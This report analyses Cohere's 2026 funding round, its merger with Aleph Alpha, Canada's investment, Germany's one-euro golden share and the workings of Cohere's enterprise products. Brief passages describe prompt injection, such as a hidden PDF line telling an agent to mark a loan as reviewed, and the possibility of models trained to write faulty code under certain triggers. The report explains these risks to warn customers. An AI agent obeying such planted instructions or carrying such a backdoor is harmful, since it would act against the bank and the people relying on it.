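Schwarz Group's stake in Cohere will be small relative to its influence. Its stake of about 20% in Aleph Alpha becomes about 2% of the combined company. If the Series E is filled and the structured financing converts to ordinary shares at the same price, the group will own about 4%. The press initially overestimated its contribution. BÖRSE ONLINE corrected a headline that said Schwarz Group was investing "billions" when nobody had disclosed what each investor was paying.

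### Growth in 2026 and the price per dollar of revenue

Cohere said in October that its ARR had grown by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026, but it did not publish the ARR figure itself. It also said that its customer count had risen twentyfold in a year to 300, including Bell Canada, Fujitsu, the banks RBC and TD, the consultancy PwC and the German submarine builder TKMS.

The twentyfold rise to 300 customers is odd because it means Cohere had only 15 a year earlier, when it was already selling to many well-known companies and developers were paying to use its models over the internet. The count probably covers a narrower group, perhaps the buyers of its workplace assistant, North. If it covers all customers, the average customer now pays about 87% less than a year ago, because revenue grew 2.65-fold while the number of customers grew 20-fold.

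A valuation-to-ARR multiple divides a company's agreed value by its annual recurring revenue. The pre-money valuation is better for this because the post-money figure includes cash that the business has yet to spend. The ARR is harder to establish and has to be estimated by multiplying an assumed figure for September 2025 by 2.65.

One candidate is the $100 million in annualised revenue that Decoder.ca's *Cohere Hits $7B Valuation With $100M Raise* (2025) reported that September. But Cohere had reportedly reached that level in May, so the figure was probably out of date. Using it would also put ARR at $265 million in September 2026, only 10% above the $240 million that the investor memo gives for the end of 2025, which would mean Cohere had almost stopped growing in 2026.

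A better base can be calculated from the memo, according to which ARR grew by more than 50% in each quarter of 2025. At that rate, ARR was at most $160 million at the end of September 2025 ($240 million ÷ 1.5). If growth was slower, as the published figures for the start of 2025 imply, the base was closer to $175 million.

| Assumed ARR, September 2025 | Implied ARR, September 2026 | $20.5 billion pre-money ÷ ARR | $25.5 billion post-money ÷ ARR |
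|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $265 million | 77 | 96 |
| $160 million | $424 million | 48 | 60 |
| $175 million | $464 million | 44 | 55 |

The best estimate is that investors paid about 48 times ARR, on an assumed base of $160 million. Without Aleph Alpha's 10% of the valuation, the multiple for Cohere alone is about 44. Both figures are rough because they rely on a leaked memo and a growth rate that Cohere published without the underlying amounts.

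Since 2025, Cohere's valuation has risen by a factor of 2.9, from about $7 billion to $20.5 billion, while its ARR has risen by a factor of 2.65. Its valuation-to-ARR multiple has therefore increased by about a tenth, regardless of the base used. If Aleph Alpha accounts for 10% of the new valuation, Cohere's own multiple has not increased.

### Whether the price is justified

The case for the price starts from this growth. A multiple of 48 is high for a company with steady revenue, but it falls quickly when revenue more than doubles each year. If Cohere's ARR grew by 165% again, it would reach about $1.1 billion in September 2027, and the October price would be 18 times that. If it grew by 80% instead, ARR would be about $760 million and the multiple would be 27.

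Investors can also argue that they have few alternatives to Cohere. Riehl describes Cohere and its French rival Mistral as the only leading AI laboratories outside the United States and China. Patrick Pichette of Inovia Capital, which has a stake in Cohere, told BetaKit that Cohere was now large and well connected enough to serve governments and regulated industries as an independent supplier.

Sceptics can argue that the price depends more on politics than on the product. The Next Web noted that $20 billion was well above both companies' previous valuations and presumed that government customers and the support of two G7 governments justified the difference. Germany plans to be an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose orders reassure others. Those orders would make revenue easier to predict, but a new government or a tighter budget could reduce them.

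The largest known investors also want more than a financial return, so they might reasonably pay more than a pension fund would. Canada and Schwarz Group could together supply $1.74 billion, over a third of the full round. Canada gets a commitment to keep the headquarters in the country and about $1.2 billion of spending on computing infrastructure there by 2030. Schwarz Group gets a major partner for its cloud service, and a high valuation for the combined company raises the value of its old stake in Aleph Alpha.

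Cohere is also much smaller than its competitors. The Next Web put Anthropic's ARR at $30 billion in April, about 70 times Cohere's estimated figure for September. If buyers care less about sovereignty in the future, Cohere would have to compete on model quality against companies that can spend far more on their models.

The evidence favours the growth argument for why Cohere's valuation rose. Two venture capital firms led the August 2025 round, before the merger and Ottawa's $1.14 billion, and investors in that round paid almost as much per dollar of revenue as investors did in October 2026. Most of the customers Cohere names are also private companies. However, Cohere has not disclosed how much of its ARR comes from governments, which would be the most useful figure for settling the argument.

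The $2 billion price for Aleph Alpha, more than 80 times its revenue, reflects political demand more than revenue. The Decoder, citing a source familiar with the plans, reported that Aleph Alpha's contracts with Germany's digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg were a major attraction for Cohere. But Baden-Württemberg had already taken responsibility for its F13 assistant away from Aleph Alpha. To earn back the price, Cohere will have to sell German authorities far more than Aleph Alpha ever did.

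## Canada and Germany as shareholders and customers

Canada has agreed to pay up to C$1.6 billion ($1.14 billion) for shares in Cohere, while Germany plans to pay one euro for a stake whose sole purpose is to give it special rights. Canada has published the main promises it obtained in return for its investment, but not the terms of its shares. Germany has disclosed very little about its special rights. Both governments also want to use Cohere's products, but neither appears to have announced a large contract with the combined company as of early December 2026.

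| | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Up to C$1.6 billion, in stages | One euro, with a larger stake under review |
| Cohere's published promises | 1,000 technical jobs and C$1.7 billion of computing by 2030; Canadian incorporation and headquarters | Jobs, research and investment in Germany, without figures |
| Control rights | Unpublished | "Far-reaching" special rights, unpublished |
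| Purchases | Memorandum of understanding from 2025 | Reported plan to become a key customer |

### What Canada gets for its money

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the investment in Montreal on 29 October, the same day as the Series E's first close. If investors fill the round and Canada pays the same price for ordinary shares, its C$1.6 billion will buy about 4.5% of a company valued at C$35.7 billion.

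The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) lists the main conditions in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*. Besides meeting its commitments on jobs, computing and headquarters, Cohere must invest in Canadian research partnerships and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Cohere will report regularly on its progress, and the government will pay in stages.

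Paying in stages gives Ottawa some leverage, because it can presumably hold back an instalment if Cohere falls behind. That leverage ends with the last payment, after which Canada has only a small shareholder's vote unless the contract gives it more. *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Scott, 2026) reports that venture capitalists were still asking which milestones Cohere has to hit and what control the government gets.

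Cohere will have to commit slightly more to computing in Canada than it receives from the Canadian government. But a company raising up to C$7 billion to build better models would buy a lot of computing anyway, so the condition mainly affects where it does so. Much of the money will leave the country again to pay for imported chips. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports that Cohere has also announced a broader plan to spend C$4 billion on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031. The government's published conditions don't include that figure.

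The headquarters condition is weaker than it looks because it allows a second headquarters in Berlin and doesn't cover ownership. An American company could buy Cohere, keep it as a Canadian subsidiary run from Toronto, and still meet every published condition. Ottawa could try to stop such a sale under the Investment Canada Act, which lets it review foreign takeovers, but it had that power before it spent any money. Its spending added to that power only if the contract includes a right that hasn't been published.

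### Ottawa's earlier support

The federal government was already paying for some of Cohere's computing. In March 2025 it finalised up to C$240 million towards a C$725 million project (Government of Canada, 2025). The money was meant to give Cohere access to a new data centre in Canada. The federal register of grants and contributions lists the agreement as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, with an end date of April 2049. Including the new investment, Ottawa has committed up to C$1.84 billion. It also has indirect stakes. The state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada invested in 2025, and Bloomberg listed the Public Sector Pension Investment Board, which manages federal employees' pensions, among the existing shareholders.

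The Canadian government's purchases from Cohere are harder to measure. In August 2025 the two signed a memorandum of understanding on AI services for use inside the government, which the government announced in *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). Such a memorandum sets out intentions and normally doesn't require the government to buy anything.

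### Germany's one-euro stake

The German digital ministry confirmed the one-euro stake on 26 November, after the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported it. The finance ministry has approved the purchase. According to *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, a spokesman said Germany would receive "concrete governance guarantees" to protect digital sovereignty. Cohere also commits to helping make Germany more competitive in AI and to securing jobs, research and investment there.

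The government has not published a list of the rights, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether Germany may veto a sale of Cohere, appoint a board member or stop the company from closing its Berlin headquarters. The rights were probably part of the merger agreement, because Cohere (2026) already advertised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" when it signed it in September. In return, Germany could offer its approval of the Aleph Alpha takeover, which it had the power to block, and the prospect of becoming a customer.

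The ministry is also considering a larger investment. Matching Canada's would cost Germany about €950 million at the exchange rate implied by Schwarz Group's commitment.

### How a golden share works

A stake like Germany's is called a golden share. One euro buys almost no votes in a company worth more than $20 billion, so the share's power comes entirely from rights that the company's articles or a separate contract attach to it. These rights typically let a government refuse a buyer, block the sale of important assets or keep the headquarters in the country. The US government obtained a golden share in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. The share lets the government veto moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or production abroad, among other things.

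Some rights would be much more useful than others to a German ministry that uses Cohere's models. A veto would let Germany block a sale to an unwelcome owner, and a board seat would give it early warning of a decision but only one vote on it. Neither would keep the ministry's software running if Cohere stopped serving it. For that, Germany would need a right to the model weights, perhaps through a copy that a third party holds and releases if Cohere withdraws.

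Germany's rights also depend on which company issues the share. If the Canadian parent issues it, Canadian company law will probably govern those rights, and Germany might have to enforce them in a Canadian court. Rights in the German subsidiary would be easier to enforce but might protect only the German business.

### Why the EU's top court often rejects golden shares

The Court of Justice of the EU has ruled against most of the golden shares that the European Commission has challenged. The EU treaties prohibit restrictions on the movement of capital between member states and with other countries. The court reasons that a government veto can discourage investors even if the government never uses it. A government may keep such a right only to protect a public interest such as security, and the right must go no further than necessary. Investors must be able to find out in advance when the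 government would use it and to challenge it in court.

Two European Court of Justice judgments from June 2002 show when a government may keep special powers over a company. France required investors to get a minister's approval before their holdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine passed certain thresholds. The court accepted that France wanted to secure its oil supply, but it struck down the rule because investors could not know on what grounds the minister would refuse. The court let Belgium keep its golden shares in two gas companies because its minister could oppose only specific decisions about strategic assets, such as pipelines, and had to do so within a deadline and give reasons that a court could review. Germany lost a case in 2007 over a law that capped any shareholder's votes in Volkswagen at 20% and gave the federal and state governments seats on the supervisory board.

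Cohere's promises to Germany cover aims that the court treats differently. Keeping AI services running for ministries and the armed forces could count as public security. Jobs and investment are economic aims, which the court does not accept as grounds for restricting the movement of capital. Germany would face less legal risk if the job commitments were ordinary contractual promises and the share carried only narrow rights over security.

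Germany can also argue that most of the earlier disputes involved former state companies, over which governments had kept special powers after privatisation. Germany never owned Cohere, and the company agreed to the rights in a negotiation. The Commission could reply that no private investor gets far-reaching rights for one euro, and that Cohere agreed to them while Germany could still block its merger. Germany's position is probably stronger than France's was, but this depends on the wording of the rights, which is unpublished.

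### Whether Germany has promised an anchor contract

heise online's *A political marriage?*, citing *Handelsblatt*, reported in April that the German government actively supported the proposed merger and intended to become a key customer. As of early December, neither the government nor Cohere appears to have published a customer contract, its value or a tender for it.

The combined company will start with Aleph Alpha's existing public contracts, including its €19 million framework agreement with the Federal Employment Agency. Even if the agency spent the full amount in one year, it would add only about 5% to Cohere's estimated annual recurring revenue of $424 million. A contract for a workplace assistant might not be much larger. Supplying 100,000 federal workstations would bring in about €31 million a year at the price Baden-Württemberg quoted for a commercial product, €26 a month per workstation.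 To increase Cohere's revenue substantially, Germany would have to buy assistants for several hundred thousand officials or add expensive specialised systems, such as those for defence.

Germany can't simply award such a contract to a company in which it holds a share. EU law requires public authorities to tender almost all large contracts. An authority can skip the tender for a company it controls like one of its own departments, but generally not if private investors own part of the company. Germany could also skip the tender if only one supplier were technically able to do the work, but that would be hard to show while Mistral sells similar products. Defence and intelligence agencies have more freedom, because EU law lets governments protect essential security interests. A large contract without an open tender is therefore most likely to come from them.

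### A Canadian parent and investors from elsewhere

In terms of ownership, Aleph Alpha's German customers will be worse off once their supplier has a parent company in Toronto. When the companies announced their plans in April, German digital minister Karsten Wildberger answered this concern by saying, "Canada is more than a partner, Canada is a friend," according to heise online's *AI Collaboration*. Chancellor Merz has also left room for some dependence on friendly countries. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that Germany must avoid becoming "entirely dependent on third parties".

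Friendship between countries is a reasonable basis for a contract of a few years, but a weaker one for systems a ministry will use for decades. German authorities came to rely on American suppliers when they also considered the United States a friend. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is stricter than Wildberger's position and would bar cloud providers under Canadian control from its highest level. A one-euro German share is unlikely to change who controls Cohere.

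Cohere defines sovereignty in a way that makes the company's own nationality less important. *Sovereign AI in Germany*, which Cohere published on 4 December, uses a definition from a study it commissioned from the research firm IDC, based on an organisation's freedom to choose and control how its AI systems are developed, run and governed. By this definition, a ministry that runs Cohere's model on its own servers and can replace it with another would be highly sovereign, whoever owns Cohere. But the ministry would still depend on decisions made in Toronto for every new version of the model.

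Cohere has more than 60 investors, according to a count by the data firm CB Insights that Trinh cites. They include the American chipmaker Nvidia and Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco. Verdict also lists the investment arms of the American chipmaker AMD and the American software company Salesforce. Cohere has not published the size of their stakes or any special rights they hold. Investors in start-ups often negotiate a say over a sale of the company, so an investor with a small stake can have more power than its votes alone give it.

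None of these investors can demand a German ministry's files just because it owns shares. The CLOUD Act applies to the company that holds the data, and an American shareholder does not by itself bring Cohere under US jurisdiction. Cohere's offices in San Francisco and New York are a more plausible basis for a US warrant. A warrant would yield little about a ministry that runs the model on its own servers, because Cohere would not have the data, but it could matter for customers that let Cohere run the system for them.

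Nvidia's influence over Cohere comes mainly from its chips, which Cohere would still need if Nvidia sold all its shares. Prosperity7 raises a different concern because a foreign state backs it. The companies have not disclosed whether the fund has a board seat or receives confidential information about customers, which a defence ministry would want to know.

### What happens if Ottawa and Berlin disagree

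The two governments have prepared more for cooperation than for conflict. In February 2026 their digital ministers signed a declaration on AI at the Munich Security Conference and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Declarations of intent like this one normally have no legal force. The governments have not published any rule for what happens when their rights in Cohere conflict.

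Jobs are the most likely cause of a dispute, because Cohere has made promises about employment in both countries and may have to cut staff if its growth slows. Its promise to Canada includes a number and a date, and Ottawa can link that promise to money it has not yet paid. The promise to Germany has no published number, and Germany has no instalments to withhold. Unless Germany's special rights include a penalty, Cohere would have a financial reason to cut staff in Heidelberg or Berlin rather than in Canada.

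An American offer for Cohere would probably unite the two governments at first, since both want an independent supplier. They could still disagree if Cohere faced bankruptcy without the sale. Canada, with up to C$1.6 billion at risk, might prefer to sell and recover some of its money, while Germany, which would have lost one euro, might prefer to refuse the buyer. If Germany's rights cover a sale of the parent company, it could block the deal. If they don't, it could still use its investment law to review the buyer's indirect takeover of Aleph Alpha, but probably could not stop the sale in Canada.

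Canada could also restrict exports of advanced AI, whether for its own security or under American pressure. A German agency with the model weights on its own servers could keep using the model, though without updates, but an agency that used Cohere's hosted service might lose access. A golden share would give Germany little protection, because Cohere would have to obey Canadian law even if it had promised a shareholder otherwise.

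### The dispute over favouring one company

The investment was controversial in Canada from the start, with policy experts questioning whether the government should pick winners. Scott reports that it is probably the federal government's largest ever investment in the shares of a single private technology company. It is about three times the size of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which the government created to buy stakes in many smaller companies. Ministers had settled on Cohere long before they announced any terms. A year earlier, industry minister Mélanie Joly had said, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion."

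Finance minister François-Philippe Champagne defended the choice, arguing that size matters in strategic industries and that other countries support their own AI companies. He called Cohere a "poster child" for government investment (Riehl, 2026, *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*). Jim Balsillie, who used to run the company behind the BlackBerry, argued that the deal undermines the case for strategic public investment.

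Canada has lost promising AI chip companies, among them Taalas and Tenstorrent, to foreign buyers or to the United States, and AI minister Evan Solomon says it is his job to give such companies reasons to stay. The condition on Cohere's headquarters serves this aim directly. But Cohere was already promising in April to stay in Canada, months before the government invested, so Canada may have paid partly for something it would have got anyway.

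Lucy Hargreaves of the policy group Build Canada objects that the government is turning into "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the firms it backs (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*). A strict privacy rule could lower the value of the government's shares, and an official choosing software might feel pressure to buy from Cohere. Ottawa could reduce these conflicts of interest by giving the shares to an independent manager and publishing its contracts with the company.

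### Who bears the risk

Canadian taxpayers could lose a lot of money. If Cohere's value fell back to the $7 billion of autumn 2025, ordinary shares bought for C$1.6 billion would be worth about C$440 million. The loss could be smaller if Canada negotiated protection against a fall in value, or if it had not yet paid every instalment. Carney argues that Canadians will also share in the gains. This is an advantage over a grant, which would give the government no profit when the shares rise. But the return depends on the price Canada paid, and it bought in at a valuation of roughly 48 times Cohere's estimated recurring revenue.

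German taxpayers have almost nothing at risk for now. A larger stake would change that and could trigger the EU's state aid rules, which limit public support that gives a company an advantage over its competitors. A government may buy shares on terms that a private investor would accept, and the simplest way to show that the terms meet this test is to invest alongside private investors at the same price. Paying too much for shares or software could count as aid.

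The German government can answer the charge of favouritism by pointing to its other partners. It has a separate plan with France to work with Mistral and the German software company SAP on AI for public administration. Ministers from both countries would chair the board, and the framework is open to additional European providers, according to the German digital ministry (BMDS). Cohere may want to join, and the two governments would then have to decide whether a Canadian company with a headquarters in Berlin counts as European.

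Canada's funding of Cohere could affect the company's sales in Europe, even though EU state-aid law does not bind Canada. Under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a company that bids for a public contract worth €250 million or more must report substantial financial support from governments outside the EU. The European Commission can then investigate whether that support allowed an unfairly low bid, and it can forbid the award. If Germany tenders a contract large enough to make it an anchor customer, Cohere may have to show the Commission terms of Canada's investment that Ottawa has not made public.

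## What a Cohere customer installs and how capable it is

A bank or ministry that buys from Cohere installs a large language model along with software that searches its documents and carries out tasks in its systems. Cohere's newest large model, Command A+, came out in May 2026. It needs little hardware but is well behind the best American and Chinese models, a gap that matters more for some tasks than others.

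In a private deployment, the customer provides the servers and operates them with Cohere's guidance, according to Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*. Cohere delivers containers, which are packages that hold a program and most of what it needs to run. They include the models, the software that passes users' requests to them, and tools for training them further on the customer's data. The customer can run the models on its own premises or in an isolated cloud, and in both cases can cut them off from outside networks so that documents, questions and answers stay inside. Cohere calls the protection in an isolated cloud "somewhat less rigorous" than on the customer's premises.

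### From a scanned contract to an answer

Suppose a loan officer wants to know whether the bank can demand early repayment from a shipping company whose debts have grown. The answer is in one clause somewhere in the bank's millions of pages of scanned contracts.

The bank prepares the pages before anyone asks a question, starting with Parse, a model that converts page images into structured text, according to LLM Reference's *Cohere Parse Models by Cohere*. A table of repayment dates should come out as a table. If Parse turns a debt limit of 4.0 into 40, every later step will use the wrong limit.

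Embed, the second model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of up to 2,048 numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value near 1 means a close match. A clause about "acceleration on breach of a leverage covenant" should score high against a question about early repayment, even though the two share hardly any words.

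The vectors go into an index, which takes up about 82 gigabytes for ten million passages if each vector has 2,048 four-byte numbers. Cohere's *Introducing Embed 5* (2026) describes two ways to shrink it. Customers can keep only the first part of each vector, which works on its own, and can store each number less precisely. With 256 one-byte numbers per vector, the same index takes up 2.6 gigabytes, but searches are somewhat less accurate. The bank has to guard the index as carefully as the contracts, because researchers have reconstructed much of a text from its vector.

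When the loan officer asks the question, Embed turns it into a vector too, and the index returns perhaps a hundred of the nearest passages. This search is fast but rough, because Embed condensed each passage before the officer asked the question. Rerank, the third model, then processes the question together with each passage and scores the pair from 0 to 1. According to Cohere, the larger version of Rerank 5 has about two billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). That is roughly a hundredth as many as Command A+, so running it on a hundred passages takes a manageable amount of compute.

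The scores also help the system avoid made-up answers. *Cohere 推出 Rerank 5 重排模型* (李, 2026) reports that a score approximates the probability that a document is useful, and that the recommended cut-off for the larger version is about 0.5. If no document reaches the cut-off, the bank's software can search again or reply "I don't know".

Command A+ receives the question with the best passages and writes the answer. It accepts up to 128,000 tokens (the fragments into which a model splits text) at once, or perhaps 250 pages of English. The older Command A accepted twice as many. The lower limit hardly matters for a question about one clause, but it could matter for a summary of a long court file. Rerank can't make up for it, because a summary needs the full document.

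### North and the user's access rights

Employees use all this through North, Cohere's workplace assistant. Cohere spent 18 months building it and tested it with the bank RBC, the computer maker Dell and others before launching it in August 2025, according to *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez On The Big AI Launch You Missed* (Konrad, 2025). Cohere's *North 2*, announced in October 2026, adds a redesigned system for agents. These are programs in which a model plans a series of steps and uses other software to carry them out. The loan officer could ask an agent to draft a letter to the shipping company and enter a review date in the bank's loan system. Administrators can cap spending for each user and for the whole organisation, and a customer can replace Cohere's models with others.

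An agent should be able to open and change only what its user can. The search has to remove forbidden documents before passing results to the language model, because the model may reveal any text it receives. When the agent writes to the loan system, that system should check the employee's rights again. Both checks depend on the bank having accurate records of each employee's permissions. Many organisations have sensitive folders that too many employees can open, and the problem often goes unnoticed until a good search tool brings up their contents.

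Access rights offer less protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a document. The shipping company could add a line to a PDF telling the agent to mark the loan as reviewed, and access rights wouldn't block this because the loan officer is allowed to do it. Requiring a person to approve such actions limits the damage, but the agent then saves less time.

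### Model Vault, the hosted alternative

Customers that don't want to run large models themselves can use Model Vault, which Cohere launched in January 2026. Cohere's *Model Vault Overview* describes servers that Cohere operates in the United States, the EU or Canada, each dedicated to one customer. By default, Cohere doesn't retain questions or answers. Cohere's *Model Vault with North* describes another setup, in which a bank runs North and keeps its documents on its own network. The bank sends the vault only the text that the language model needs, but that text can still include the confidential clause.

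For more sensitive work, Cohere sells an encrypted version designed to stop whoever runs the servers from reading the text. The processors decrypt the text only in a protected area that the operator's software can't read. Before the customer's computer sends anything, it checks a cryptographic certificate showing which hardware and code are at the other end. Cohere promises in its *Encrypted Vault Overview* that neither it nor the cloud operator can see the text. If the protection works, a court order to Cohere would produce nothing readable. Researchers have broken earlier versions of such hardware protection, though many of their attacks needed physical access to the machine.

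The encrypted version is so far available only in the United States, with the EU and Canada "coming soon". For now, a German ministry must choose between an unencrypted vault in Europe and an encrypted one in the United States, where the operator can't read the files. Cohere could still switch off either one.

| | Customer's own data centre | Standard Vault | Encrypted Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sit | Customer's building | US, EU or Canada | US |
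| Whose courts can demand them | Customer's own | Also those with power over Cohere or the cloud company | The same, but the operator has no readable text |
| Who can switch it off | Customer | Cohere or the cloud company | Cohere or the cloud company |
| Who holds the running copy of the weights | Customer | Cohere | Cohere |

The answer to the fifth question, who owns the supplier, is the same in every column.

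### What Aleph Alpha adds

Aleph Alpha contributes small models for European languages and a different way of feeding text into a model. Most language models split text using a fixed list of tokens, which developers compile before training, often from largely English text. Common English words are usually one token each, but a long German word such as "Grundstücksverkehrsgenehmigung" (a permit to transfer land) breaks into many. The model then needs more computation for the same content, and the tokens may not match the parts of the word that carry its meaning.

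Aleph Alpha's design, the Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformer (HAT), has no such list. A small network combines the characters of each word into one vector, a large network processes the text word by word, and another small network spells out the next word. The large network, which does most of the computing, runs once per word regardless of the word's length. SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026), which calls the design HAL, reports Aleph Alpha's view that it handles unexpected input, such as an unfamiliar language, better.

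Cohere has tackled the same problem by compiling a better list of tokens. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that the new list improved efficiency by 20% for Arabic, 18% for Japanese and 16% for Korean. Moving a model as large as Command A+ to Aleph Alpha's HAT design would take extensive retraining. It would also create work for customers, because the standard software for running models is designed for ordinary tokens. The combined company is therefore more likely to try HAT in small, specialised models first.

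Two other pieces of Aleph Alpha's research fit Cohere's products more easily. Deutscher mentions a software library that can make language models run twice as fast, and a method for reducing false answers in systems that search documents. The method trains a model with both helpful and deliberately misleading passages, so that it learns to answer when the evidence supports an answer and decline otherwise. Rerank is meant to keep bad passages from reaching the model, and this training would help when some get through.

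In October 2026, weeks after signing the merger agreement, Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, the news agency dpa-AFX reported. The company had given up competing with the best models two years earlier, so Kolibri is probably for narrower work, such as sorting applications or extracting details from forms. Cohere will have to decide whether to keep selling it to German ministries alongside Command A+.

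### AISLE and the security of private systems

Cohere has also bought AISLE, a security company whose software finds and repairs previously unknown flaws in other software. Cohere announced the plan on 15 October 2026, saying it would buy AISLE to build a business called Cohere Cyber, and reported on 13 November that the purchase was complete. AISLE's Ondrej Vlcek will run the new business, and Jaya Baloo will become Cohere's chief information security officer. The team behind cubic, an AI code review tool, is also joining.

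The purchase addresses a weakness of private deployment. A customer that runs its own AI system also has to secure it, including its servers, containers and connections to other programs. Air-gapped systems are harder to attack but get patches late. AISLE's tools could check a bank's software on the bank's premises, without the bank sending its source code to an outside company. This works only if the tools perform well with a model the bank can run itself. If they need a frontier lab's model, an air-gapped customer can't use them at full strength.

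In the November announcement, Cohere also listed Aleph Alpha among four acquisitions it had "completed" in 2026. But it linked that statement to September's signing agreement, so the wording is weak evidence that the deal has closed.

### How Command A+ compares with other models

Command A+ is a large improvement on Cohere's previous models. By Cohere's own measurements, it scored 85% on a test of simulated telecom customer service, up from 37% for Command A Reasoning, released nine months earlier. Scores also rose from 3% to 25% on a set of hard command-line tasks, and from 39% to 54% on a test of how well the model used information that North had saved from earlier conversations. Another language model graded that last test, so its scores are less reliable than the others.

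Independent results are less favorable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Command A+ 37 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. LabIndex, a site that tracks models, attributes the score to version 4.0 of the index and ranks Command A+ 29th of 87 models. On the same version, Artificial Analysis had already given 50 points to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5 in February 2026, and 57 to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The "other leading open models" that Cohere says Command A+ outperformed therefore can't include the best Chinese ones.

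The gap has probably grown since. At the start of December, Command A+ was still the newest Command model in Cohere's published catalogue. Artificial Analysis's top three models in November were, in order, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, all released long after Command A+. Cohere describes Command A+ as the last of its family, so a new generation is presumably on the way, and the October funding round should pay for a lot of training.

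### Where the gap matters

Answering the loan officer's question depends more on search than on the model. No model can answer it without the contract, and even one much weaker than the best can copy out the right clause once it has the contract. Gomez told Konrad that people are used to AI systems that are "half blind" because companies won't share their most valuable information with them.

李 reports a test that supports Gomez's argument. With Cohere's search tools, an agent answered 52% of questions correctly, compared with 39% when it used BM25, a standard method of ranking documents by keywords. It also needed up to 41% fewer tokens. The figures appear to be Cohere's own. BM25 dates from the 1990s, so a bank that already has a modern search system would gain less. The agent still got almost half the answers wrong with Cohere's tools, so good search is not enough to answer hard questions.

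A better model matters most when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake in 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, the success rate is 82%. A small difference in reliability per step can determine whether an agent can work alone or an employee has to check everything it does. Writing software takes many steps, and Command A+ failed three-quarters of the hard command-line tasks. A better model is also especially valuable in cyber defence, because attackers may be using the best models available.

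A ministry might therefore find that Cohere works well for summaries, translation and searching its files but is too weak for modernising old software. American suppliers also offer stronger models in isolated clouds, so the choice between capability and access to internal data is less stark than Gomez suggests.

### Running an open-weight model without Cohere

A customer that wants a strong model and its own copy of the weights can download an open-weight model. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A lag of three to six months is tolerable for most office work, so Cohere can't justify its prices by the quality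 of its large model.

The Command A+ weights are free to download under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Command A+*. The licence lets anyone use, change and resell them, including for profit. If Cohere stopped serving Germany, a German ministry could legally keep running the model, and any German company could host it. The government's golden share might not guarantee that. Customers that get the model from Cohere itself accept more restrictions, because Cohere applies its commercial terms and usage policy to those deployments.

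This freedom doesn't extend to everything a customer installs. Parse is proprietary, and the small model Command R7B has a licence that forbids commercial use, according to Cohere's *Models Overview*. A bank that built its loan system on Parse and North would have to replace them if its contract ended, though it could keep the language model. Cohere presumably gives away Command A+ because it expects to earn money from its other products. Baden-Württemberg's F13 assistant shows that a determined customer can replace those too.

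Licences for other open-weight models vary. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, an earlier model, allowed commercial use but required very large commercial products to display the model's name. A customer should read the terms for each new version, since a developer can change them for the next model or stop publishing weights.

Many Western organisations distrust Chinese models for reasons beyond the licence. Their most common fear is that data will flow to China, which is a risk with Chinese companies' own apps and hosted services but not with a copy of the model on a server without an outside connection. Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. A developer could train a model to write faulty code in certain circumstances, and nobody can yet prove from a model's weights that this hasn't happened. Unintended security weaknesses are better documented. In September 2025 the US government's Center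 for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents running on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The centre belongs to a government that competes with China, and the model is now old, but such attacks, known as prompt injection, are a particular danger for an agent with access to a bank's systems.

Cohere's Model Vault offers DeepSeek, GLM, MiMo and Qwen, all from Chinese developers, alongside American open models and Cohere's own, so Cohere doesn't treat Chinese origin as disqualifying. Ergo avoids the distrust of Chinese models, but its developer, Amazon, is an American hyperscaler. That matters less when a ministry runs the weights on its own machines, though the ministry would still depend on Amazon for the next version.

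Command A+ keeps one practical advantage over the strongest open models, its smaller size. Its 218 billion parameters take 436 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each. Cohere also publishes a four-bit version that takes 109 gigabytes, with what it calls "virtually no quality degradation". Two of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, with 80 gigabytes each, can hold the four-bit version and still have room for users' requests. Kimi K2, which had a trillion parameters, would need seven H100s for its weights alone at four bits.

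Command A+ uses only 25 billion of its parameters for each token. This makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may use different parameters.

### When owning the servers is cheaper

A ministry could pay by the token through Cohere's API, the interface to its hosted models. Spheron's *Cohere API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs* (2026) lists the older Command A at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the ministry's average request contained 5,000 tokens of question and documents and produced a 500-token answer, it would cost $0.0125 for input and $0.005 for output, or 1.75 cents in total.

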